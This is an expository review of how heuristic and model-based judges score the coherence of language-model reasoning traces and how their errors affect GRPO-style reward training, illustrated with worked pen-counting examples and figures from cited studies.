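# Scoring the coherence of a language model's reasoning: heuristic and model-based judges, their reliability, and the effect of their errors on training

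## Reasoning traces, judges and rewards

A large language model can write out its reasoning before it gives an answer. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and have built many programs, called judges, to grade it. A judge can grade coherence, which is whether the question or earlier steps have supplied what each step relies on. Coherence is separate from validity, which is whether a step is correct given what comes before it. A heuristic judge applies a fixed formula to the text, while a model-based judge is a language model or a trained classifier. Both kinds pass some bad text and fail some good text. These errors matter most when the grade is used as a reward in training, because training then moves the model towards whatever earns a high grade.

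*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey by Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), distinguishes the query, the trace and the answer. The query is the whole input, including any documents that come with the question. For example, it might be "A baker fills five boxes with 12 rolls each and drops seven rolls. How many remain?" The trace might be "Five boxes of 12 make 60 rolls. Seven fell, so 60 − 7 = 53", and the answer is 53. A judge can grade this trace as a whole or sentence by sentence.

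### Cutting a trace into steps

Grading a reasoning trace step by step requires a definition of a step, and researchers have not agreed on one. *TRACES* (2026), a method for stopping a model's reasoning early, lists four main ways to divide a trace. The first is to split it at every sentence or even every token, though a single step in mathematics often takes several sentences. The second is to split it at paragraph breaks. The third is to use special markers that the model writes as it reasons, or its entropy, a measure of how uncertain its next-token prediction is. The fourth is to have a language model split the finished trace into steps.

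Reasoning traces are usually split into steps at paragraph breaks, in practice double newlines, as *Reasoning Jury* (2026) notes. There is little evidence for this choice. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) adopts it while acknowledging that few researchers have tested it, and relies mainly on the precedent of PRM800K, a large dataset in which people labelled newline-separated steps. A double newline reflects a model's formatting habits as much as its logic. In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give an example in which "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" is one step and the equation it introduces is the next, so a judge that sees only the first step has nothing to assess.

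Xiong and colleagues then taught models to mark their own steps, each with a single purpose. The average number of steps per trace fell from 9.6 to 6.0 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 9.9 to 6.8 for one with 7 billion, with accuracy almost unchanged. For models that reason at length before answering, they found that splitting at double newlines produces more than 150 steps of about 30 tokens each. Two simple rules can differ just as much. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) compared splitting at blank lines, with a cap of eight units, to splitting at single newlines. The median was 2 units with blank lines and 8 with single newlines for a Mistral model, and 7 and 25 for the study's reference model.

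*Reasoning Jury* points out that a language model asked to split a trace into steps may split it differently on each run, and may change the wording, so that the judge grades text that differs from the original. To prevent changes in wording, Xiong and colleagues generated eight segmentations of each response and discarded any that did not reproduce the original exactly. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) relies on an instruction to leave the wording unchanged. Splitting traces at transition words, with a separate list for each model, takes less computation. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tried this on 545 traces from one model and matched 91.5% of the resulting units to a reference segmentation. Nearly all the mismatches were steps that the reference separated but this method left joined. A language model produced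 the reference, however, so the figure measures agreement between two automatic methods.

The same reasoning can receive different scores depending on how it is divided into steps. If a judge averages over steps, a trace with one bad step scores 0.83 when it has six steps and 0.90 when it has ten. Stricter rules are more sensitive to the number of steps. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) counts a solution as correct only if every step passes, which is equivalent to multiplying the verdicts together. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of good steps, independently of one another, a flawless trace passes under this rule 89% of the time when it is divided into six steps, 82% when it is divided into ten, and about 5% when it is divided into 150.

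The choice of unit also affects how well a judge performs after training. Xiong and colleagues trained judges on both kinds of step and tested them on ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which human annotators had marked the first wrong step. ProcessBench tests validity rather than coherence. For a small judge trained by reinforcement learning, switching from double newlines to self-marked steps raised the score from 32.4 to 36.1. For one trained by supervised learning, the switch made no real difference (27.5 against 27.2). A better unit therefore does not always improve the judge, but trace scores based on different units are hardly comparable.

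### Right answers from unsound reasoning

Checking an answer is much easier than checking a trace, but a correct answer can come with an invalid trace. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, where the share of correct answers with invalid traces reached 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, give an example of such a trace. The problem is to find all pairs of functions that satisfy a certain equation. The model tries two pairs, and both fail. It then states the correct pair without deriving it, checks it only for n = 1, and declares it the only solution. A final-answer checker would give this trace full marks. The researchers call the jump a Miracle Step. It is close to a pure failure of coherence, because nothing earlier in the trace leads to it.

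To investigate where the answer comes from if not from the reasoning, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and checked its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct one for 83% of the problems on which the model had produced Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of those on which its reasoning had other flaws. Memorised answers would explain this difference, though the researchers concede that the link is a correlation.

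Larger models also give answers based on unsound reasoning. On 32 questions chosen by Mang and colleagues, the reasoning was unsound for 4 of 29 answers from GPT-5 (2025) and 12 of 25 from o4-mini (2025). They chose these questions because every correct answer from their own small model had been unsound, so the rates do not carry over to ordinary questions. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning in 50 to 69% of correct answers from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but it identified flawed reasoning using an automatic score with a cutoff of 0.8.

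Such percentages also depend on which errors the graders ignore. Mang and colleagues count a minor error as a flaw even when it does not affect the answer, and 15 of the 131 flaws they classified are of this kind. The human annotators in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) could ignore such errors, so the two studies would report different rates for the same traces.

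### What people do with a trace score

The simplest use of a score is to evaluate models. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) has a language model grade each trace from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including coherence, and uses the average to compare models that may have similar accuracy. A user can also sample several responses from a model and keep the one with the highest score. Xiong and colleagues did this step by step, discarding any step their judge rejected and letting the model try again up to five times. Their 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of competition math problems, rose from 73.3% to as much as 79.0%.

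Developers also use scores to filter training data, keeping the better traces and training the model to imitate them. The most demanding use of scores is as rewards in reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) explains that filtering by correct answer reinforces every surviving response equally and ignores the rest. Reinforcement learning also makes poor responses less likely, and it can vary the strength of each adjustment according to the score.

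### How a reward changes the model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It samples a group of responses to one question, each with its own trace and answer. A checker or judge gives each response a numerical reward. The training algorithm then uses these rewards to adjust the policy, making some responses more likely and others less likely.

Which ones? *DeepSeekMath* introduced a method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), that settles the matter by comparison within the group. Each response gets a group-relative advantage:

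A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

Here r_i is the reward of response i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the rewards of the whole group. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the policy writes four responses, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two are right, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right responses get +1 each and the wrong ones −1. If three are right, they get +0.58 each and the wrong one gets −1.73. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes this as common in practice. Real groups are larger than four, and *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports sampling 16 responses per question.

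The advantage applies to the whole response. If the reward depends only on the answer, a careful derivation and a Miracle Step that reach the same answer receive the same advantage. This is the main argument for including the trace in the reward.

The usual way to do so is a composite reward, which adds a weighted coherence component to answer accuracy:

r_i = a_i + λc_i

where a_i is 1 or 0 for the answer, c_i is the judge's coherence score between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much coherence counts. With λ = 0.5, the group of four might come out as follows.

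| Response | Answer | Coherence score | Advantage, answer only | Composite reward | Advantage, composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 1.0 | +1.00 | 1.5 | +1.31 |
| 2 | right | 0.2 | +1.00 | 1.1 | +0.59 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.8 | −1.00 | 0.4 | −0.68 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.2 | −1.00 | 0.1 | −1.22 |

Right answers still rank above wrong ones, and within each pair the more coherent trace now ranks higher. But suppose all four answers are right and the coherence scores are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. The advantages are then +1, +1, −1 and −1, exactly as large as those between right and wrong answers, because dividing by the standard deviation gives the rewards the same spread however little they differ. A small λ does not prevent this, because λ cancels out here. Some variants of the method omit the division, including one that Gupta and Joshi cite as Dr. GRPO.

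Published composite rewards differ in what they add. To stop its model mixing English and Chinese, DeepSeek-AI added the proportion of words in the trace that belong to the target language, and accepted a slight loss of performance. *Genesis* (2026), which deals with reasoning over images, uses a judge model to check adjacent steps for contradictions and circular reasoning, and includes its score in the reward alongside answer correctness. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) rewards coverage of the evidence and the direction of the link between evidence and explanation. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 52.1% accuracy with both terms and about 50% with either one removed. *TRACE* (2026) adds a score for the argumentative structure of the trace, and gives accuracy a weight of 2.0 to keep the answer dominant. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, was 84.69% with the structural score and 77.86%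 without it. These gains in answer accuracy make the approach look promising, but they do not establish that the traces became more coherent.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A judge that passes or fails a reasoning step or trace can make two kinds of error. It can pass an incoherent one (a false acceptance) or fail a coherent one (a false rejection). If the judge gives a graded score, someone has to choose a cutoff for passing, and a stricter cutoff reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

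The more familiar terms, "false positive" and "false negative", have different meanings in different papers. In work on rewards, "positive" means that the judge approved. Gupta and Joshi define a false positive as a reward for an incorrect response, and *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a test of proof checking, likewise uses the term for accepting a flawed proof. The meanings are reversed when the judge is treated as an error detector. In *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of doing economic theory with AI agents, a false positive is an unwarranted objection to sound work and a false negative is an error that the verifier missed. Mang and colleagues call a solution a false positive if it has the right answer but unsound reasoning, regardless of how any judge assessed it. A low false positive rate can therefore mean that the judge rarely accepts flawed work, that it rarely objects to sound work,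 or that the policy reasons well.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives examples of false rejection and false acceptance, though in checkers of final answers rather than coherence judges. A rule-based checker rejected 0.028672 when the expected answer was the equivalent fraction 448/15625. A language model accepted a response that had miscopied the sum in the question and ended in a row of empty answer boxes. Over 500 problems, the rule-based checker made 52 false rejections and no false acceptances, while the language model made 81 false rejections and 168 false acceptances. Dividing these counts by 500 does not give the standard error rates, because the false acceptance rate is a share of the wrong responses only and the false rejection rate is a share of the right ones. Subtracting both rates from 1 gives J, a standard measure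 of how informative a judge's verdicts are.

Unlike an answer checker, a coherence judge usually has no answer key, and every trace leaves something out. *AdvancedMathBench* describes verifiers that reject valid proofs for skipping routine intermediate steps. Whether such a rejection is a mistake or identifies a real gap depends on how much the reader can be expected to fill in.

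## What coherence means in a reasoning trace

A step is coherent if it relies only on what came before it in the question or the trace, and a trace is coherent if every step in it is. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of an incoherent step that reads "Next, we add 42 to 16" in a trace that never explains the 42. A reader can check the sum but can't tell why the model is adding those two numbers.

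The definition derives from Wang, Min and colleagues (2022). Their paper, *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, examines why worked examples in a prompt help a model to reason. It defines coherence as correct order, meaning that no step depends on a later one. In one example, two sisters have 32 and 42 chocolates, and the next step adds these to get 74. Moving the sum before the sentence that introduces 32 and 42 would make the reasoning incoherent.

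Lee and Hockenmaier's definition is slightly stricter. Wang and colleagues also wrote a deliberately bad solution to the chocolates problem, which includes the line "45 − 6 = 39" with an unexplained 6. They still described this solution as coherent overall, since its steps are in order. Under the stricter definition, the 6 is a fault because no earlier step supplies it.

### Coherence and the other criteria

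Lee and Hockenmaier sort the qualities that judges look for into factuality, validity, coherence and utility. A step can fail several of these at once, and passing one does not guarantee passing another.

Factuality is agreement with reliable sources. Groundedness, a narrower form of factuality, is agreement with the query. If a document in the query gives Einstein's year of birth as 1879 and a reasoning step gives 1789, the step is ungrounded. In mathematics, a grounded step uses the question's numbers and constraints correctly. Factuality also covers knowledge that the query does not contain, such as common sense, which is harder for a judge to check.

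The meaning of validity depends on the subject. In work on factual and commonsense questions, a step is valid if the earlier steps entail it or, on a looser reading, if it does not contradict them. In mathematics and logic, a step is valid if its calculation or inference is correct. The looser reading causes confusion because some researchers call the same property coherence.

Utility is a step's contribution to reaching the correct answer. Lee and Hockenmaier illustrate it with the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24. Given 5, 7, 6 and 4, the step 5 + 7 = 12 is useful because 12 − 6 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24. The step 5 × 7 = 35 is just as valid, but it leaves 35, 6 and 4, which can't make 24. Some researchers estimate utility by having a model continue from the step many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer.

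This taxonomy does not include faithfulness. A trace is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer, and a model can write a coherent, valid trace for an answer it reached in some other way. Other papers use the word differently. Lee and Hockenmaier call steps "unfaithful" if they are wrong but still lead to the correct answer. Sun, Zuo and colleagues, in *FACT-E*, use faithfulness to mean that one step really depends on another, which is closer to coherence and validity.

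### One problem, five traces

These distinctions are easier to test on a small problem. A shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens. Fifteen pens are faulty, and the shop packs the good ones in bags of 9. How many bags does it fill? The answer is 9. The table gives five traces for this problem, with a verdict on each trace as a whole.

| Trace | Text | Coherence | Validity | Groundedness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
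| A, intact | 12 × 8 = 96 pens. 96 − 15 = 81 good pens. 81 ÷ 9 = 9 bags. | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B, shuffled | 81 ÷ 9 = 9 bags. 12 × 8 = 96 pens. 96 − 15 = 81 good pens. | no | yes | yes | yes |
| C, subtraction omitted | 12 × 8 = 96 pens. 81 ÷ 9 = 9 bags. | no | yes, if the reader may infer the 81 | yes | yes |
| D, subtraction wrong | 12 × 8 = 96 pens. 96 − 15 = 72 good pens. 72 ÷ 9 = 8 bags. | yes | no | yes | no |
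| E, hesitant | 12 × 8 = 96 pens. Wait, are there 12 boxes? Yes. 96 − 15 = 81 good pens. Hmm, 81 + 15 = 96, so that is right. 81 ÷ 9 = 9 bags. | yes | yes | yes | yes, though the checks add little |

Trace B is incoherent because its first step uses 81 before any step has produced it. The other two steps are in order, so B scores two thirds if the step scores are averaged and zero if every step must pass. Lee and Hockenmaier describe shuffling as an easy way to make incoherent traces, because it can put a step before the ones it depends on. The steps are still valid because the reader can deduce every number from the question.

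The 81 appears in C without explanation. Whether C is valid depends on how validity is defined. The division is correct, and the 81 follows from 96 and the 15 in the question, but a judge that requires each step to follow directly from the written steps would reject C.

Trace D is the reverse case. Its last step takes 72 from the previous step and correctly divides it by 9 to get 8, but the subtraction that produced 72 was wrong. Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish direct errors, such as the wrong subtraction, from accumulated errors, such as the correct division that starts from its result. A judge that ignores accumulated errors marks two of D's three steps as valid, while a judge that counts them marks only the first as valid.

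The hesitations in E make it longer but not less coherent. Models that reason at length write many such checks, and Lee and Hockenmaier warn that existing judges are poorly suited to them. Suppose the model had first written 72 in E, noticed the mistake and changed it to 81. A judge that gives each step a single score would mark the 72 down exactly as in D, where the model never corrected it.

The table has no column for faithfulness because the text alone cannot show whether a trace is faithful. A model could have recalled the answer 9 and written trace A afterwards.

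Wang and colleagues showed that coherence and validity also have separate effects on a model. They gave InstructGPT, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, worked examples and tested it on 800 questions from GSM8K. It answered 48.5% correctly with intact examples, 39.5% when the reasoning in the examples was invalid, and 23.1% when the parts of the reasoning were in random order. With no reasoning in the examples, it scored 15.4%. Shuffling only the numbers lowered accuracy to 35.8%, while shuffling only the wording lowered it to 25.8%, so the order of the wording mattered more than the order of the numbers.

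These results concern examples in a prompt, and good examples need not have the same qualities as good traces. The comparison is also imperfect because some of the invalid examples contain unexplained numbers, like the 6 above. It does show that a model's output can depend only slightly on whether a worked example is correct and much more on whether it is in order.

### Rival senses of the word

Many researchers who score coherence define it differently. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) use the word in two ways in *ROSCOE*, a suite of automatic scores for reasoning traces. One is as the name of a reasoning error, "Coherency", which covers steps that contradict each other or do not form a cohesive story. They list a missing step as a separate error, so they would classify trace C as missing a step, while Lee and Hockenmaier would call it incoherent.

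The absence of contradiction is a weak requirement. B and C meet it because neither has two steps that contradict each other. D also meets it, because its subtraction is false but doesn't contradict any other step. Only the phrase about a cohesive story might rule out B. The *Genesis* reward described earlier partly relies on this sense of coherence.

Golovneva and colleagues also have a group of "language coherence" scores, which measure fluency, meaning how grammatical the text is and how predictable it is to GPT-2 Large, an older language model. The interruptions in E could easily lower its score, while D reads as smoothly as A.

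A more recent group of methods equates coherence with similarity between steps. A small model turns each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and a formula compares the embeddings. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies this to models that reason about sound, comparing the trace's description of the recording with the analysis, and the analysis with the reasoning that follows. *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (2026) looks for a gradual flow of information without abrupt or unjustified jumps.

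Similarity between steps can be a sign of coherence, but a trace can easily have one without the other. All the steps in the pens problem are about pens, and D differs from A only in a few digits, so a similarity score has little basis for distinguishing them. A proof that finishes one case and turns to another changes subject abruptly, but it is still coherent if the question supplies what the new case needs. Very short traces cause another problem. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) gives the maximum score to any trace with a single step, because there is no second step to compare it with. Under this rule, "The shop fills 9 bags" would get the maximum score on its own. The paper acknowledges that the rule inflates the coherence scores of short traces.

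Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, come closer to Lee and Hockenmaier. They call a step coherent if it follows logically from the preceding steps. Read strictly, this is the entailment version of validity, and the wrong subtraction in D would fail it. But they treat coherence as distinct from correctness, and had experts in mathematics education label it separately. Their other criterion, relevance, combines groundedness with utility, because a relevant step must fit the question and help solve it.

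These differences affect what a reported score means. If a developer reports that training raised coherence from 0.7 to 0.8, the model may be explaining its numbers more fully, contradicting itself less, writing smoother English or staying closer to one topic. Only the first would help a reader check the answer.

### What a trace may leave out

Even when people agree on the definition of coherence, they disagree about particular traces. Lee and Hockenmaier consider coherence more subjective than the other criteria. They cite WorldTree V2, a collection of explanations for school science questions, which includes trivial statements such as "A part of something is present in that something". Dalvi and colleagues (2021) annotated these statements as necessary to the explanation, while Ott and colleagues (2023) annotated them as unnecessary.

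Trace C raises the same difficulty. Most adults can subtract 15 from 96 in their heads, so a colleague reading C would probably recognise the 81 after a moment, but a teacher marking a child's homework would want to see the subtraction. They would label C differently without either misreading it.

Trace A has gaps too, because it leaves unstated the assumptions that the faulty pens were among the 96 and that every box was full. No trace would pass if a judge required every such assumption to be stated. But if the judge allowed any gap that a clever reader could fill, trace C would pass, and so would much sketchier traces. A usable definition of coherence therefore has to specify the intended reader, and few published definitions do.

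Order is also partly a matter of convention. Golovneva and colleagues print a trace in which GPT-3, asked whether a traveller will be near the Pacific Ocean, first answers that this is not likely and then gives the reasons. People often explain things in this order. The opening step is incoherent by the definition above, as in trace B, but a reader who wants an explanation may find nothing wrong with it. Answering first is more objectionable when the trace is supposed to show how the model worked out the answer.

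Lee and Hockenmaier attribute the shortage of coherence judges and datasets to this kind of disagreement. They list only four judging methods that cover coherence, compared with more than thirty that cover validity or utility. They suggest that researchers collect human labels for which steps a trace can omit. Such labels would help, but they would reflect the labelers' expectations.

### Local coherence and the whole argument

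Coherence is a local property, so a judge checks it one step at a time, looking for whether each step has what it needs. The whole argument is valid only if the answer follows from the question. Trace D shows the difference, because one false step spoils the answer even though every later step has what it needs.

An argument can also fail even when every step is correct. Suppose a model writes "12 × 8 = 96 pens. 96 ÷ 9 = 10 full bags, with 6 pens left over." Both calculations are correct, and every number they use comes from the question or the step before, but the trace leaves out the faulty pens. A judge that checks only whether each step has its premises will miss this omission.

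Do and colleagues took 100 model-written solutions to GSM8K problems, half of them with at least one invalid step, and had three experts label every step for relevance and coherence. Among the flawed solutions, those whose steps were all relevant and coherent reached the right answer 52% of the time, against 24% for the rest. These percentages are rough because there were only about 50 flawed solutions. The result suggests that flawed solutions succeed more often when their steps are relevant and coherent, though these qualities are far from guaranteeing a right answer.

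The same researchers instructed two large models to keep every step relevant and coherent. Accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American competition exam, rose by an average of 1.1 percentage points. That is about a third of a question per 30-question exam, which is too small a gain to show that attention to coherence improves answers.

A smooth trace can also mislead the judge. Sun and colleagues report that models evaluating their own reasoning may confidently judge it coherent even when one step does not imply the next. In a trace like D, a judge cannot tell from the orderly layout that the subtraction is wrong.

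### Coherence after training on answers alone

Training with a reward that depends only on the final answer might still make reasoning traces more coherent. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, tested this with the half-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-0.5B. They trained it with GRPO on the GSM8K training questions, sampling five responses per question and using a reward that did not depend on the reasoning. They then compared the trained model with the original (base) model on the test questions, sampling 1, 4 or 16 responses to each.

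Samineni and colleagues could not formally verify the steps at scale, so they used the absence of errors instead and called it trace coherence. GPT-4o translated each response into first-order logic, a formal notation for statements about objects and their relations, and then looked for four types of error. A false premise is a misreading of the question, such as treating a monthly salary as an annual one. A false rule is a wrong operation or inference, or a missing necessary step. A calculator error is an arithmetic mistake such as 9 ÷ 3 = 4, and a format error is a final answer outside the required box.

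Only omitting a necessary step fits Lee and Hockenmaier's definition of incoherence. The other errors mostly concern groundedness and validity. In one example from the judge's instructions, 80 students like basketball and 60 like chess, and the response adds the two numbers to get 140 without subtracting the students who like both. Every number has a source, but the judge is instructed to apply a false-rule tag, so the trace counts as incoherent. Trace B would probably pass, because none of the error types concerns the order of steps.

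Trace C would probably fail, judging by another example in Samineni and colleagues' instructions. Alice pays $54,000 for 3,600 acorns, and the response gives the price per acorn as 15 without showing the division. Samineni and colleagues count this as an error, but find none in a second response that writes out 54,000 ÷ 3,600 = 15. They also tell the judge, GPT-4o, to flag an omission only if the step is truly necessary, and to leave doubtful cases unflagged. GPT-4o therefore has to decide when a step is too trivial to need stating, which the annotators of WorldTree V2 disagreed about.

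Samineni and colleagues scored coherence only where the answer was correct. When a model gave several responses to a question, they counted it as coherent on that question if at least one correct response had no errors. They sorted the questions into four groups according to which model answered correctly.

| Pattern | Base model | Trained model | Trace coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | wrong | wrong | no score for either model |
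| 01 | wrong | right | about 85% for the trained model, 0% for the base model |
| 10 (rare) | right | wrong | no score for the trained model |
| 11 | right | right | up to 96% for the trained model, and lower for the base model |

They concluded that training on answers alone improved local coherence, most of all on questions the model had learned to answer. They also cautioned that this improvement does not guarantee valid reasoning or correct solutions, and that claims of better reasoning after such training may rest only on local coherence.

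The rise from 0% to about 85% gives almost no information about coherence. The base model scores 0% in pattern 01 because its answers are wrong, and only a trace with a correct answer can count as coherent under this measure. Its traces on those questions might have been full of gaps or resembled trace D.

Pattern 11 is a fairer comparison, since both models answered correctly. But the rule that one error-free response is enough favours whichever model has more correct responses. Suppose each correct response from either model has a 50% chance of being free of errors. If the base model gets 2 of its 16 responses right and the trained model gets 8 right, their coherence scores on that question will average 75% and 99.6%, even though the trained model's individual traces are no better. This problem doesn't arise with a single response per question, and Samineni and colleagues report an improvement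 there too.

The judge is another weakness. GPT-4o's accuracy was 57.8% on a set of responses labelled by people. The set contained 100 responses without errors and 25 for each type of error, so if accuracy here means the share of correct labels, a judge that always answered "no error" would have scored 50%. Part of the shortfall came from format errors, which tend to disappear in the translation into logic. Even so, a difference between two models' scores can easily come from the effect of their styles on such a judge.

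The caution about validity is sound, but the experiment did not demonstrate it. Showing coherence without validity would require scoring traces like D and finding them coherent. Samineni and colleagues excluded every trace with a wrong answer and did not measure validity separately. They also state that validity implies coherence, which is true if coherence means freedom from errors, but not under Lee and Hockenmaier's definition, by which the shuffled trace B is valid but incoherent. The study supports the narrower claim that, after training on answers alone, a small model's correct answers to school arithmetic problems usually came with traces in which GPT-4o found no error.

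*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026), a follow-up with the same model and questions, suggests a different conclusion. It compares a reward for the final answer with a reward for the share of intermediate calculations that match a reference solution. It also measures trace validity, which requires a trace to be free of contradictions, invalid transformations and unsupported jumps. This definition covers much of what other researchers mean by coherence. The paper measures trace validity on 45 questions and accuracy on all 1,319 test questions.

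| Training reward | Answer accuracy | Trace validity |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 33.13% | 0.56 |
| Final answer only | 53.75% | 0.40 |
| Matching steps only | 63.73% | 0.22 |
| 90% matching steps, 10% final answer | 61.10% | 0.60 |

Palandye and colleagues found that the model with the most correct answers had the least orderly traces. It repeated steps, digressed and returned, and often contradicted itself, even though it was rewarded for getting individual steps right. Their abstract says this model had higher step validity, which these figures do not support. Giving the final answer a small weight in the reward raised trace validity from 0.22 to 0.60, or from 10 of the 45 questions to 27, and lowered accuracy by less than three points.

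Training on answers alone appears to have lowered trace validity here, from 0.56 to 0.40, whereas Samineni and colleagues reported an improvement in coherence. The drop is 7 questions out of 45 and could be due to chance. The two studies also scored different sets of traces, because Samineni and colleagues left out every trace with a wrong answer. It is still unclear whether training on answers alone makes traces more coherent.

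## Heuristic coherence scores

Researchers were scoring the coherence of ordinary prose long before language models wrote reasoning traces. Barzilay and Lapata (2008), in *Modeling Local Coherence*, represent a text as a grid with a row for each sentence and a column for each entity, meaning a person or thing the text mentions. Each cell records whether the entity is the sentence's subject, its object, in some other role or absent. Their example, a six-sentence news summary about Microsoft, has 15 entities, so its grid contains 75 transitions between consecutive sentences. In six of these, a proportion of 0.08, an entity goes from subject to absent. Barzilay and Lapata use the proportions of each type of transition to rank texts, on the assumption that coherent texts repeatedly mention a few main entities.

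They also introduced the shuffle test, in which a program must tell an article from a copy with its sentences shuffled. Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, trained the language model RoBERTa on this task and reached 97.8% on Wall Street Journal articles. They suspected that it had learned to recognise shuffling rather than coherence. They then used GPT-2, without training it on the task, and picked the version to which it gave the higher probability. Across three kinds of text, this method was right 94.5% of the time when they shuffled single sentences, but only 77.9% when they shuffled blocks of five, which keeps more neighbouring sentences together. People still got 94% of the newspaper articles right with blocks of five. Faulty reasoning traces are probably closer to the harder version, because a model that skips a premise or misreads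 the question can still write its steps in a sensible order.

### Fluency

The simplest scores measure only how natural the wording is. One of the fluency scores in ROSCOE, the suite by Golovneva and colleagues, is inverse perplexity. GPT-2 Large reads the trace and gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. The score is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

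inverse perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01, the score is 0.19. If the last token were as predictable as the others, the score would be 0.5. But a token's predictability doesn't reliably show whether it is correct. GPT-2, for example, is weak at arithmetic, so after "96 − 15 =" it may give 72 about as high a probability as 81.

ROSCOE also has a version that computes perplexity within each step and ignores the steps before it. Its grammar score treats steps separately too:

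grammar = (1/N) × Σ p_gram(step i)

Here N is the number of steps and p_gram is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the step is acceptable English. Neither score depends on the order of the steps. In the pens problem from the previous section, the shuffled trace B contains the same steps as the intact trace A, so both traces get the same value on each score.

The accuracy of perplexity as a coherence score also depends heavily on which model computes it. In the shuffle test on newspaper articles, where random guessing would get 50%, Laban and colleagues got 47.2% with the smallest GPT-2 they tried, 91.2% with the medium one and 73.2% with the large one.

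### Similarity between steps

The embedding scores from the previous section compare each step with the next. They average the cosine similarity of neighbouring embeddings:

coherence = (1/(N − 1)) × Σ cos(f(sᵢ), f(sᵢ₊₁))

Here f(s) is the embedding of step s. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the audio models follow a fixed template of perception, analysis, reasoning and answer. The score is the average of the two cosines between the first three parts, or 0 if any of the three is missing.

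*OncoReason* (Hemadri, Guruju and colleagues, 2025) used a similar score on 24,950 traces about cancer patients. DeepSeek-R1 had written each trace from the patient's survival outcome and a summary of their record. Coherence averaged 0.463 and ranged from 0.179 to 0.812. The researchers took the average as a sign that consecutive steps were logically continuous.

An average cosine of 0.463 does not establish logical continuity. Hemadri and colleagues give no score for the same steps in random order or for steps from different patients, so readers cannot tell whether 0.463 is high. They also did not compare the score with human judgements of coherence. In *Beyond Accuracy*, an average of 0.463 was the lowest of nine models on one of the two benchmarks. The two studies divide traces differently, so their scores are not comparable, but this result is still a reason not to interpret a particular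 cosine as logical continuity. Hemadri and colleagues later trained models with GRPO, but they rewarded correct predictions and format and did not use this score.

Word overlap is a cruder kind of similarity, simple enough to calculate by hand. For the pens problem, it can be measured as the cosine between neighbouring steps' counts of each word and number, ignoring symbols.

| Trace | Average cosine |
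|---|---|
| A, intact | 0.31 |
| B, shuffled | 0.22 |
| C, subtraction omitted | 0.00 |
| C, with its second step reworded as "81 pens ÷ 9 pens = 9 bags" | 0.32 |
| D, subtraction wrong | 0.34 |

Trace D scores higher than A only because A's last step happens to contain the number 9 twice. D is coherent by the definition in the previous section, so its high score is correct, but a reader who took the score as a sign of sound logic would accept a false subtraction. Trace C initially scores zero because its two steps share no words or numbers. Mentioning pens twice raises its score to match A's, although the 81 is still not derived from anything.

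A trained embedding model would give different values. It would probably rate the two steps of C as fairly similar even without the rewording, since both are short calculations about the same pens. This is an untested prediction based on how such models work.

High similarity between steps can also be a fault. ROSCOE's repetition score, (1 − the highest cosine between any two steps)/2, falls as steps become more alike. A trace that repeated one sentence six times would get the maximum coherence score from the averaging formula but the minimum repetition score from ROSCOE.

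Human ratings provide only weak evidence for the similarity score. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the rank correlation between the two was 0.295, with a p-value of 0.234, so it could easily be due to chance. That p-value matches a sample of 18, which suggests that each data point was one model's average on one benchmark, across nine models and two benchmarks. If so, the result does not show whether the score can identify the better of two traces. The average of all six scores in the framework had a higher correlation with human ratings, 0.671, but most of those scores measure other things, such as whether the sounds in the description match the recording.

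### Contradiction between steps

A natural-language-inference model takes two sentences and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Golovneva and colleagues run such a model on every pair of steps and base the score on the worst pair:

self-consistency = 1 − max p_contradiction(step i, step j), for all j < i

A second score compares each step with each sentence of the question in the same way. One clear contradiction brings either score close to zero, on the principle that it undermines the whole argument.

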